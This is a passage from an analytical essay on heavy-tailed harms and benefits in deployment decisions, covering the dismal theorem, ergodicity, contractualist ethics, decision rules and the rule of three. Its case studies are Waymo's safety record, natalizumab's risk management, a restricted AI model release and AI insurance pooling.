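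In his main example, the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed, but people have to estimate its spread from limited data. Their uncertainty about the spread turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution, which has power-law tails. The probability of a large fall in the logarithm therefore declines only as a power of the fall's size, while the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially with it.

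This is true even if the tail is fairly light. Suppose the tail index is 10 and η is 2. A fall of 20 in the logarithm is about 1,000 times rarer than a fall of 10, but an extra dollar is about 485 million times as valuable after the larger fall. The expected value of an extra dollar is therefore infinite, and society should apparently sacrifice almost anything to provide it. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

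Weitzman gets a finite answer by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilization's end. The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if they value survival at 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. At the lower floor, an extra dollar is worth a million times as much as it is today. Weitzman stresses that this limit doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the answer can still be enormous and depends on where the limit is set.

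Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Besides risk aversion and a heavy tail, it requires the value of an extra dollar to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and to grow faster than the probability of such low consumption shrinks. A society with such values would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of an impact. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

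Nordhaus also checked whether declines in output per person had a heavy enough tail for the theorem to apply, using data from 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He estimated a tail index of 4.2 for declines of more than about 15%, and 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for declines of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail is too light, because with an index of 3 the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4.

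That threshold seems too high by one. The expected value of an extra dollar is the average of (1/c)^η, which is finite only if η is below the tail index of 1/c, so if the index is 3, an η of 3 is enough to make it infinite. For the largest declines, the estimated index of 2.4 is less than one standard error above the value of 2 that Weitzman uses for η. The data therefore don't settle whether the expected value is finite, and no country's history shows how likely a worldwide collapse is.

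The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. An evaluator faces the same choice when deciding how large a harm to include. It also matters whether the decision affects the catastrophe. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts are no reason to prefer one policy to another.

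### Ruin and compounding

The improved system's expected value exists, but its operator may go bankrupt before earning it. Suppose the operator starts with $100,000 in reserve and has no insurance. A $400,000 loss will bankrupt the operator unless it has already earned another $300,000, which takes about 50,000 decisions on average. The chance that the loss comes first is about 40%. An operator with $100 million could absorb the same loss and continue, so whether the system is a good investment or a reckless one can depend on the operator's reserves.

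Gains and losses that multiply wealth can cause ruin without any single disaster. Peters, in *The infamous coin toss*, describes a bet that adds 50% to the player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. A player with $100 will have either $150 or $60 after one toss, an average of $105, or a 5% gain. But one heads and one tails, in either order, turn $100 into $90, a loss of about 5% per toss.

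After 100 tosses, the average wealth is about $13,000, but the typical player has about 50 cents and only 14% of players are ahead. Players with at least 71 heads, about one in 60,000, account for more than half of the average. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) likewise attributes the rising average to a few exponentially growing fortunes, while almost everyone else's wealth becomes negligible. Repeated multiplication in effect creates a very heavy benefit tail.

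A process is ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value, as *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) explains. Wealth in this bet is not ergodic, so *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) recommends judging gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. This criterion favours smaller bets. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth on each toss typically gains about 0.6% per toss.

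Sharing wealth also helps when the players' results are independent. If three players toss separate coins and divide their combined wealth equally after every round, they typically gain about 1.6% per round. But if one toss decides the result for all three, sharing has no effect. Operators that use the same AI model may face the same problem, because one fault can affect all of them at once.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, show that maximizing growth can also lead to bad choices. In their example, a person starts with $10,000 and chooses between two processes that last three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance each round of losing practically everything. More than 99.9% of the time, it leaves $10 million. Almost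 everyone would choose the second process, even though the rare loss is so extreme that its average growth rate is lower. Over 10,000 rounds, however, the second process would lead to ruin about 63% of the time, so the better choice depends on the number of rounds as well as the growth rate.

### Expected value without a long run

Doctor and colleagues also point out that expected utility theory can apply to a decision made only once. Its usual defence is a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

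This defence doesn't require maximizing expected dollars or expected lives saved. Tarsney explains that the utility function can be any increasing function of lives saved, so it can be as cautious as the person likes. The consistency conditions don't even require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10. Justifying rare harms by adding up lives or dollars therefore requires another argument, and Tarsney notes that most philosophers reject the long-run argument.

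Tarsney offers a replacement based on background uncertainty. Suppose someone can choose between 100 extra years of happy life and a 10% chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates the other. But if a magic box will also add or subtract a random number of years, typically thousands, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any total the person might care about, so it dominates.

Dominance disappears if the gamble is a 1 in 100,000 chance of 15 million years, even though the expected gain is the same. The argument therefore supports expected value when the stakes are small compared with the background uncertainty. Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is equivalent to at least a billion lives for someone who cares about all welfare in the universe, so even a system that might kill thousands could count as an ordinary risk for that person. The argument is weaker for a hospital or company concerned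 only with its own patients or customers, because a rare disaster could be larger than everything else the organization is uncertain about.

### Adding gains and harms on one scale

Adding up dollars assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, losing $50,000 hurts a person who has $60,000 about three times as much as gaining $50,000 would help. Logarithmic utility also makes the tail of very large gains much lighter, but the harm from a loss grows without limit as the person's remaining wealth approaches zero.

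Some people think no scale can combine one person's harm with another's benefit. Suppose a system gives ten million people an extra hour of enjoyment each and kills one person. The enjoyment adds up to more than 1,100 years, far longer than anyone lives, but many people would still think the system is wrong.

Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, giving many people an hour of enjoyment can't justify one person's death. An action is permissible only if no one could reasonably reject a rule that allows it, and objections are compared one person at a time. The victim's objection to dying is much stronger than any one person's objection to losing an hour of enjoyment. But comparing single objections can't explain why killing a thousand people is worse than killing one. This makes the theory a poor guide to heavy-tailed harms, which are often severe because they affect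 many people.

### Risks to many and certain harm to someone

Suppose a system gives each of a million people a benefit worth $50 and exposes each to a one-in-a-million risk of death. At the US value of a statistical life, that risk costs each person about $14, so everyone has a good reason to accept the system in advance. But the same individual risks can produce very different outcomes:

| Source of the risk | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies | Deaths if anyone dies |
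|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, independent risk for each person | 1 | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
| The system is certain to kill one random person | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| One rare fault would kill everybody | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 million |

Expected deaths are the same in all three cases, and so is each individual's risk. "Ex ante" contractualists would permit all three, because they judge a rule by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. "Ex post" contractualists judge it by what actually happens to people. They would object on behalf of whoever dies, since nobody else loses more than $50 if the system is banned.

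Suppose the system will certainly kill one person with a known allergy. The expected number of deaths is still one, but this person's risk is 100%, and $50 does not justify it. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* defends giving priority to people we know to exist over victims who may never exist, even if the expected loss is equal. That priority is a reason to protect the allergic patient first, but it could also lead an evaluator to neglect a disaster whose victims nobody can identify.

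In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen argues that the ex ante view can make a decision depend on morally irrelevant facts about who the victims are, and that the ex post view gives counterintuitive verdicts about socially useful risks. Suikkanen proposes counting both the risks people live under and the harms they actually suffer. An evaluator who follows this proposal would report the highest individual risk as well as the expected number of victims.

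### Compensation and consent

If the operator again keeps all the gains but pays only the first $100,000 of any loss, the improved system earns it an average of $5 per decision, while everyone else loses a combined $3. Because the total is positive, the operator could pay the others $3 per decision and still keep $2. The system therefore passes economists' Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. If the operator never pays, its ability to do so doesn't help the victims.

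A heavy harm tail also makes it hard to compensate victims. If the operator puts $3 per decision into a fund, it needs 100,000 decisions to collect the $300,000 that one loss costs other people, and there is a 63% chance that a loss occurs before then. Victims can rely on compensation only if the operator has the money at the start or an insurer promises to pay. Even then, no payment can compensate a person who has died.

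*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism often can't explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation. If a risk was acceptable to each person beforehand, the people it harms seem to have no clear complaint afterwards. This seems a serious weakness, because actual compensation is often part of what makes the risk acceptable.

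Consent can justify some risks that compensation can't. A patient may accept an experimental treatment with a small chance of death because nothing else is likely to work. To consent, the patient needs to know roughly how likely and how severe the harms are, but when harms are heavy tailed, even the developer may not know. Bystanders usually have no chance to consent. If everyone exposed to the risk also shares the benefits, each person has a reason to accept it, which helps but doesn't amount to consent.

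Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, criticizes expected utility theory for overlooking who bears the risks. This problem arises in economic development when investors receive the profits and local people bear the danger.

### Three decision rules

If any of the four premises fails, a positive expected value isn't enough to justify a system's harms. The three main decision rules are to maximize expected value, to maximize it subject to a limit on severe harm, and, most cautiously, to bound the worst case first and then choose the best remaining option.

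Suppose the operator can add a human review to the improved system, and the review prevents nine tenths of the large losses but also four fifths of the large gains. The operator can also limit the system to small decisions, which rules out both large losses and large gains.

| | Improved system | With review | Small decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| $50,000 gain | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Never |
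| $400,000 loss | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | Never |
| Expected value per decision | +$2.00 | +$1.60 | +$1.00 |
| Chance of a large loss in 10,000 decisions | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

An operator that maximizes expected value would choose the improved system without review. If the operator accepts at most a 1% chance of a large loss in 10,000 decisions, it should add the review. If it must rule out any loss above $100,000, it should make only small decisions.

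**Maximizing expected value** gives every dollar or life equal weight and needs no arbitrary cut-off. It works best when the operator makes many independent decisions, can survive the losses, and shares the gains with the people at risk or compensates them. But it can let tiny probabilities determine the decision. Tarsney cites Nick Bostrom's calculation that reducing the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth more than a billion lives, because the future might contain so many people.

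The choice can also depend on small errors in the estimates. If large losses are more than about 11% more common than the table shows, both with and without review, the reviewed system has the higher expected value. If they are more than 25% more common, even the small-decisions version beats the improved system. Estimating the loss rate to within 11% would require observing about 80 losses, which would take about eight million decisions without review. The reasons for expecting a heavy tail of benefits may also be reasons to expect a heavy tail of harms, as Kokotajlo and Oprea warned about charitable projects.

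**A limit on severe harm** protects against such errors and costs only 40 cents per decision in this example. It also lets the operator keep a fifth of the large gains. But the limit's exact level is hard to defend, since a 1.1% risk is hardly worse than a 1% risk. A limit on probability alone ignores severity, so the operator may need a stricter limit for larger losses.

Limits set separately for each operator can also add up to a large total risk. If 100 operators each accept a 1% chance of a large loss, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is 63%. Somebody therefore has to limit the total risk as well as each operator's share.

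Bounding the worst case first makes the most sense when a loss would be irreversible, because no later gain can make up for it. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that researchers trying to keep advanced AI compatible with human values must bound its worst outcomes instead of optimizing average performance. He compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

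The aviation target allows catastrophic failures but sets a very strict limit on their probability. Navaie doesn't propose the same number for AI, because researchers lack the failure records and stable conditions needed to apply it. He instead asks for stronger evidence of safety as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

A rule against any possible severe harm would forbid almost everything if taken literally. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) discusses this objection to the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. One reply is that a risk violates the right only above some threshold, which turns the strict rule into a limit on severe harm. Doing nothing can also have a terrible worst case, such as when a hospital refuses to use a system that might have detected an epidemic.

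### What caution costs

The benefits lost through caution can also be lives and health. Suppose the amounts in the table are days of healthy life instead of dollars. Over ten million decisions, using the small-decisions version instead of the improved system would lose an expected ten million days, or about 27,000 years. Adding the review would lose about 11,000 years. The people who lose those years are as real as the victims of a large failure, but harder to identify, because nobody can say whom an unused system would have saved.

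This objection to caution is strong when the estimates are good and the same people face both the risks and the benefits, but weaker when the estimates are poor. If large losses are twice as common as the table shows, the improved system's expected value is −2 days per decision, while the review's is still +1.2. An evaluator can make the trade-off clear by stating how much expected benefit each limit gives up, how large an error in the loss rate would cancel that benefit, and who would bear the loss.

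## Deciding on use when tests cannot settle the tails

Operators often have to decide whether to use a system after a trial in which no severe harm occurred. Such a trial puts an upper bound on how common severe harms are likely to be, but the bound is usually too loose to show that the system is worth using. The operator then has to choose how widely to use the system, and with what restrictions.

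### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes n independent decisions, each with the same probability p of causing a severe harm. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out every p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest p it leaves open therefore satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if the three-outcome system makes 150,000 decisions without a loss, its loss rate could still be 3/150,000, or one in 50,000. At that rate, the expected loss would be $8 per decision, more than the $6 expected benefit.

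One harm in the record raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

The rule doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. If 20 developers each tested a copy of the three-outcome system on 150,000 decisions, on average one would get a misleadingly clean record.

The tested decisions must also be independent and resemble those in later use. If a trading system fails only in market crashes, 150,000 decisions in a calm year provide almost no evidence about its losses in a crash. After a software update, the old record counts only if the update added no new way to fail.

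### What restrictions can do

The operator can change the system's outcomes as well as measure them. The table shows the three-outcome system under several restrictions. As in the stratified audit, one decision in 1,000 is high-stakes, and these decisions produce all the large losses and none of the large gains.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Expected value per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −$2.00 |
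| Cap on each loss | No loss exceeds $100,000, and gains are unaffected | +$4.00 |
| Human approval of high-stakes decisions | Each review costs $100, and reviewers stop half the losses | +$1.90 |
| A delay before decisions take effect | Staff cancel three quarters of the losses, but a fifth of the gains disappear | +$3.00 |
| Refusing high-stakes decisions | No large losses | +$6.00 |
| Insurance for losses above $100,000 | The premium is 20% above the expected payout | −$3.20 |

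Insurance lowers the expected value because it moves the loss to someone else and adds the insurer's costs. It can still be useful, because the operator pays a premium of $7.20 per decision and can see from ordinary accounts that the system loses money.

Human approval is harder at scale. At 2.5 billion decisions a day, reviewers would have to check 2.5 million of them. Only one high-stakes decision in 50 leads to a loss, so reviewers may also get into the habit of approving everything.

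### Staged exposure

In staged exposure, the operator starts with a few users or small stakes and expands only if the results meet conditions set in advance. This limits how many decisions the system makes before the operator knows more, but it doesn't change the value of a decision.

Setting the conditions in advance matters because the three-outcome system shows a profit until its first loss. An operator who can choose when to stop will have many chances to report a success.

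Stopping permanently at the first loss is too crude a rule. Over 150,000 decisions, it would stop the harmful three-outcome system 95% of the time, but it would also stop the improved version, which is worth +$2 per decision, 78% of the time. A better rule is to stop if 15 losses occur within a million decisions, which would stop the harmful system about 90% of the time and the improved one about 8% of the time. But 15 losses cost $6 million, and if each loss were the worst kind of accident, nobody would accept 15 of them to learn whether a system is safe.

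For severe harms, the rule for pausing use should count near misses, because they are more common than losses. If there is one loss per 50,000 decisions and 100 near misses for every loss, 10,000 decisions would produce an average of about 20 near misses and 0.2 losses. The operator can pause and investigate when near misses exceed a set number. This assumes that near misses and losses have the same causes.

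When harms are delayed, the operator must also limit the number of decisions whose results are not yet known. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and losses take 30 days to appear, 300,000 decisions are unresolved at any time. Even if the operator stops the system at the first sign of trouble, those decisions will produce six more losses on average, costing $2.4 million.

### When a cap also removes the gains

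Capping each loss at $100,000 reduces the expected harm from $8 to $2 per decision, so the expected value rises to $1 + $5 − $2 = $4. Showing at 95% confidence that the expected harm is below the $6 benefit then takes 50,000 clean test decisions instead of 200,000.

This assumes that the cap does not reduce the gains. Many real caps limit the size of the action instead. If a trading system can hold only a quarter of its usual position, its large gains may fall to $12,500 along with its losses. The expected value is then 1 + 1.25 − 2 = +$0.25. If the ordinary earnings shrink by the same proportion, the expected value is −$0.50, because dividing every outcome by four can't make a losing system profitable.

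A cap reduces potential gains least when gains and losses come through different channels. For example, a research agent that can read anything but can't spend money or delete files loses little of its chance of making a discovery. The reduction is greatest when the same large commitment produces both extreme gains and extreme losses, as in venture investing.

A cap on liability limits only what the liable party pays, and other people still suffer the rest of the loss. A cap on each action can also fail if one fault triggers several actions, such as four of $100,000 each, so the operator also needs a cap on the total.

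### Undoing harm

An operator who can reverse an action needs less certainty before allowing it. Blockchains offer some evidence of this, because many have emergency powers to stop or freeze transactions. On the Sui blockchain, an emergency freeze held $162 million of stolen assets until a vote backed by 90.9% of the stake authorized their recovery.

Elem and Talmon compared emergency measures using records of 705 exploits. Narrow measures, such as freezing particular accounts or switching off one feature, contained losses about as well as stopping a whole application or chain, and were slightly faster at the median. This suggests that an operator can often stop a harm without stopping everyone's benefits, but it isn't conclusive, because people may have chosen narrow measures for the exploits that were easiest to contain. An attacker or a dishonest insider could also misuse the emergency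 power.

### Waymo: 270 million miles and the freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its published reductions imply roughly these numbers:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
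|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Even a count of three serious crashes is enough to show a difference, because its 95% upper limit is about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. The company chose the methods, but an outside study also found a large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a road-safety institute founded by insurers, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police.

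Deaths are too rare to support the same conclusion. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates that human driving in the United States caused 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. By the rule of three, a record of that length with no deaths would only show that Waymo's rate is no higher than about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate.

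Kalra and Paddock (2016) warned in *Driving to Safety* that proving reliability by driving could take millions or even billions of miles. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes their calculation that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a failure. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

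Waymo's record includes a death. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died, according to the website Humanoid Liability. Counting that crash raises the upper limit to about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. Excluding it seems fair because the Waymo was waiting at a red light, but the figure for human drivers also includes deaths in which some of the drivers did nothing wrong. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes another death in August 2026, when a different vehicle threw a pedestrian into a Waymo's path. That crash falls outside the five areas and the period that the record covers.

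The comparison is rough because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo considers its mileage too low to support a conclusion about deaths. If its true rate were 82% below the human rate, Waymo would need about 430 million miles to have a four in five chance of showing that its rate is lower.

There are reasons to expect fewer deaths with Waymo's cars than with human drivers. The cars don't speed, and they have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. The company also reports that its software avoided most of the crashes in simulations based on fatal crashes of human-driven cars in Chandler, Arizona. But simulations of human drivers' crashes can't reveal kinds of failure that only driverless cars have.

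Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after one such failure, in which several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The company updated its software in a recall and prepared to return at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

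California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's reason, that cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the corrective action after May. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

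The 271-million-mile record doesn't contradict this decision, because its human benchmark excludes freeways and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The department acted on near misses, which makes sense when one car entering a work zone could kill several people. It also left Waymo free to operate on city streets, where the evidence of benefit is strongest. If Waymo's comparison is right, moving those trips back to human drivers would cause about three more injury crashes per million miles.

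The order will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. A numerical target would make that condition easier to judge. For example, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closures they meet, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without an entry. Three months of driving after the July return evidently didn't settle the question, but tests on staged and simulated closures could supply many more encounters.

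### Natalizumab: finding out who is at risk

Natalizumab (Tysabri), a drug for multiple sclerosis, reduced relapses by about two thirds compared with a placebo in a two-year trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004 based on one-year results. Three months later, the manufacturers, Biogen and Elan, withdrew it because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that is often disabling and sometimes fatal. Doctors soon identified a third case.

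Researchers then examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and estimated the risk of the infection at about one in 1,000 over an average of 18 months, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. At a risk of one in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of containing no case. The infection is also rare in the first year of treatment, so a one-year trial would probably have missed it even with more patients.

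The drug returned to the market in June 2006, after many patients had told the FDA's advisers that they would accept the risk. Every US patient, prescriber and infusion centre had to register, and staff had to check for symptoms before each infusion. Doctors were told that they should generally not combine it with other drugs that suppress the immune system. The programme staged exposure and recorded everyone who received the drug, so later cases could be compared with a known number of patients.

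By early 2012, about 100,000 people had taken natalizumab and 212 had developed PML, a rate of 2.1 per 1,000. This was about double the first estimate but within its interval. The larger record also showed who was most at risk. The JC virus, which many people carry without symptoms, causes PML. The risk was below 0.1 per 1,000 among patients without antibodies to the virus, and about 11 per 1,000 among those who had antibodies, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and had used natalizumab for more than two years.

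The antibody test predicts the harm but not the benefit, so doctors can use it to avoid most of the harm without selecting patients who gain less from the drug. Few restrictions separate harm from benefit this well. Patients without antibodies still need repeat tests because they can catch the virus later. A patient with a high risk and severe disease may still reasonably choose the drug, since the same person receives the benefit and bears the danger.

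### Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Defenders who learn of a flaw can repair it, but attackers can use it to break in. The same discovery can therefore lead to extreme benefit or extreme harm, depending on who has it, and weakening the model's ability would reduce both.

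Anthropic instead limited who had access at first, so that defenders could repair their systems before a wider release (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). If defenders repaired half of the remaining flaws each month, an eighth would be left after three months. Each further month of restriction would then prevent less harm than the one before, while people without access would lose the same benefits every month.

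Other developers' progress also limits how long a head start can last. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that is right, restricting Mythos could protect people for about seven months at most, unless other developers restricted their models too.

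A clean record in a limited release of this kind also provides little evidence about what criminals would do with the model, because the selected organizations wanted to protect software. The rule of three applies only to users like those in the trial. Testers who deliberately try to get around the safeguards can provide better evidence, but their results don't show how often misuse would occur.

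On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Trout and colleagues report that Mythos-class models were then removed, and that wider deployments faced bans or delays, partly on national security grounds, because the US government appeared to doubt both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. A later version, Claude Fable 5.2, was publicly available by November.

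It is hard to say whether the head start was worthwhile. That depends on how many serious flaws defenders repaired during it, and how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited.

### Insurance, and why pooling can fail

Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, and each pays a premium of $12,000. The insurer collects $12 million and expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance that it pays more than $21 million in a given year is below 1 in 1,000, so a modest reserve is enough.

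Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and one fault would hit them all. Each company's chance of a loss is still 1%, and the insurer's expected payout is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and $1 billion in the rest, which is more than 80 years of premiums. Trout and colleagues consider such a shared fault a serious possibility for AI agents, because three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. Many developers can switch to another supplier if a model fails, which reduces the danger from outages but doesn't undo harm that a fault has already done.

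Pooling can also fail when losses are independent, if a single one can exceed the rest of the insurer's policies combined. By the earlier formula for averages, the spread of the average claim changes with the number of policies n as n^(1/α − 1):

| Tail index of claims | Spread of the average claim with 1,000 policies, compared with one |
|---|---|
| Any finite variance | 1/32 |
| 1.5 | 1/10 |
| 1.2 | about 1/3 |
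| 1 | the same |
| 0.74 | 11 times as large |

When α is below 1, each new policy adds more exposure to a catastrophe than its premium can cover. The last row uses the index Henderson and colleagues found for the number of victims in cyber incidents, so this problem may arise in practice, although costs can have a different index. An insurer can restore pooling by limiting each payout, but the operator or the victims then bear any losses above the limit.

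Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier. They estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% overall. Over a similar period, the largest cases went from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths and lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. An average over ordinary uses would reflect the falling incident rate but miss the growing severity of the largest cases.

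The incident data are noisy, and the rise in the largest cases is weaker evidence of a change in the tail than it looks. If incidents quadruple and severity follows a power law with α = 1.5, the largest incident will be about 2.5 times as large on average even if the tail hasn't changed.

Past claims are a poor guide to insurance prices when the technology changes within months, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests of each system as well. These tests should help with common failures. For rare ones, which tests often miss, they recommend modelling disasters that could hit many customers at once and limiting cover for them. A developer who can retrain a system to make its rare failures easier to forecast might also get cheaper cover.

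Insurers can reduce harm too. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims records to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Better equipment presumably explains part of this.

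Trout and colleagues think insurers that cooperate could offer companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. Several of the authors work for insurers or for a company that specializes in AI insurance, so they may be optimistic. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. For larger losses they suggest a mutual fund among AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, and government guarantees.

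Insurance cover can also disappear after the first disaster. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, major building projects stopped and airlines couldn't fly until governments stepped in. An operator whose case for using a system depends on insurance should check whether the cover would continue after a large loss elsewhere in the industry, and plan to restrict the system if it would not.
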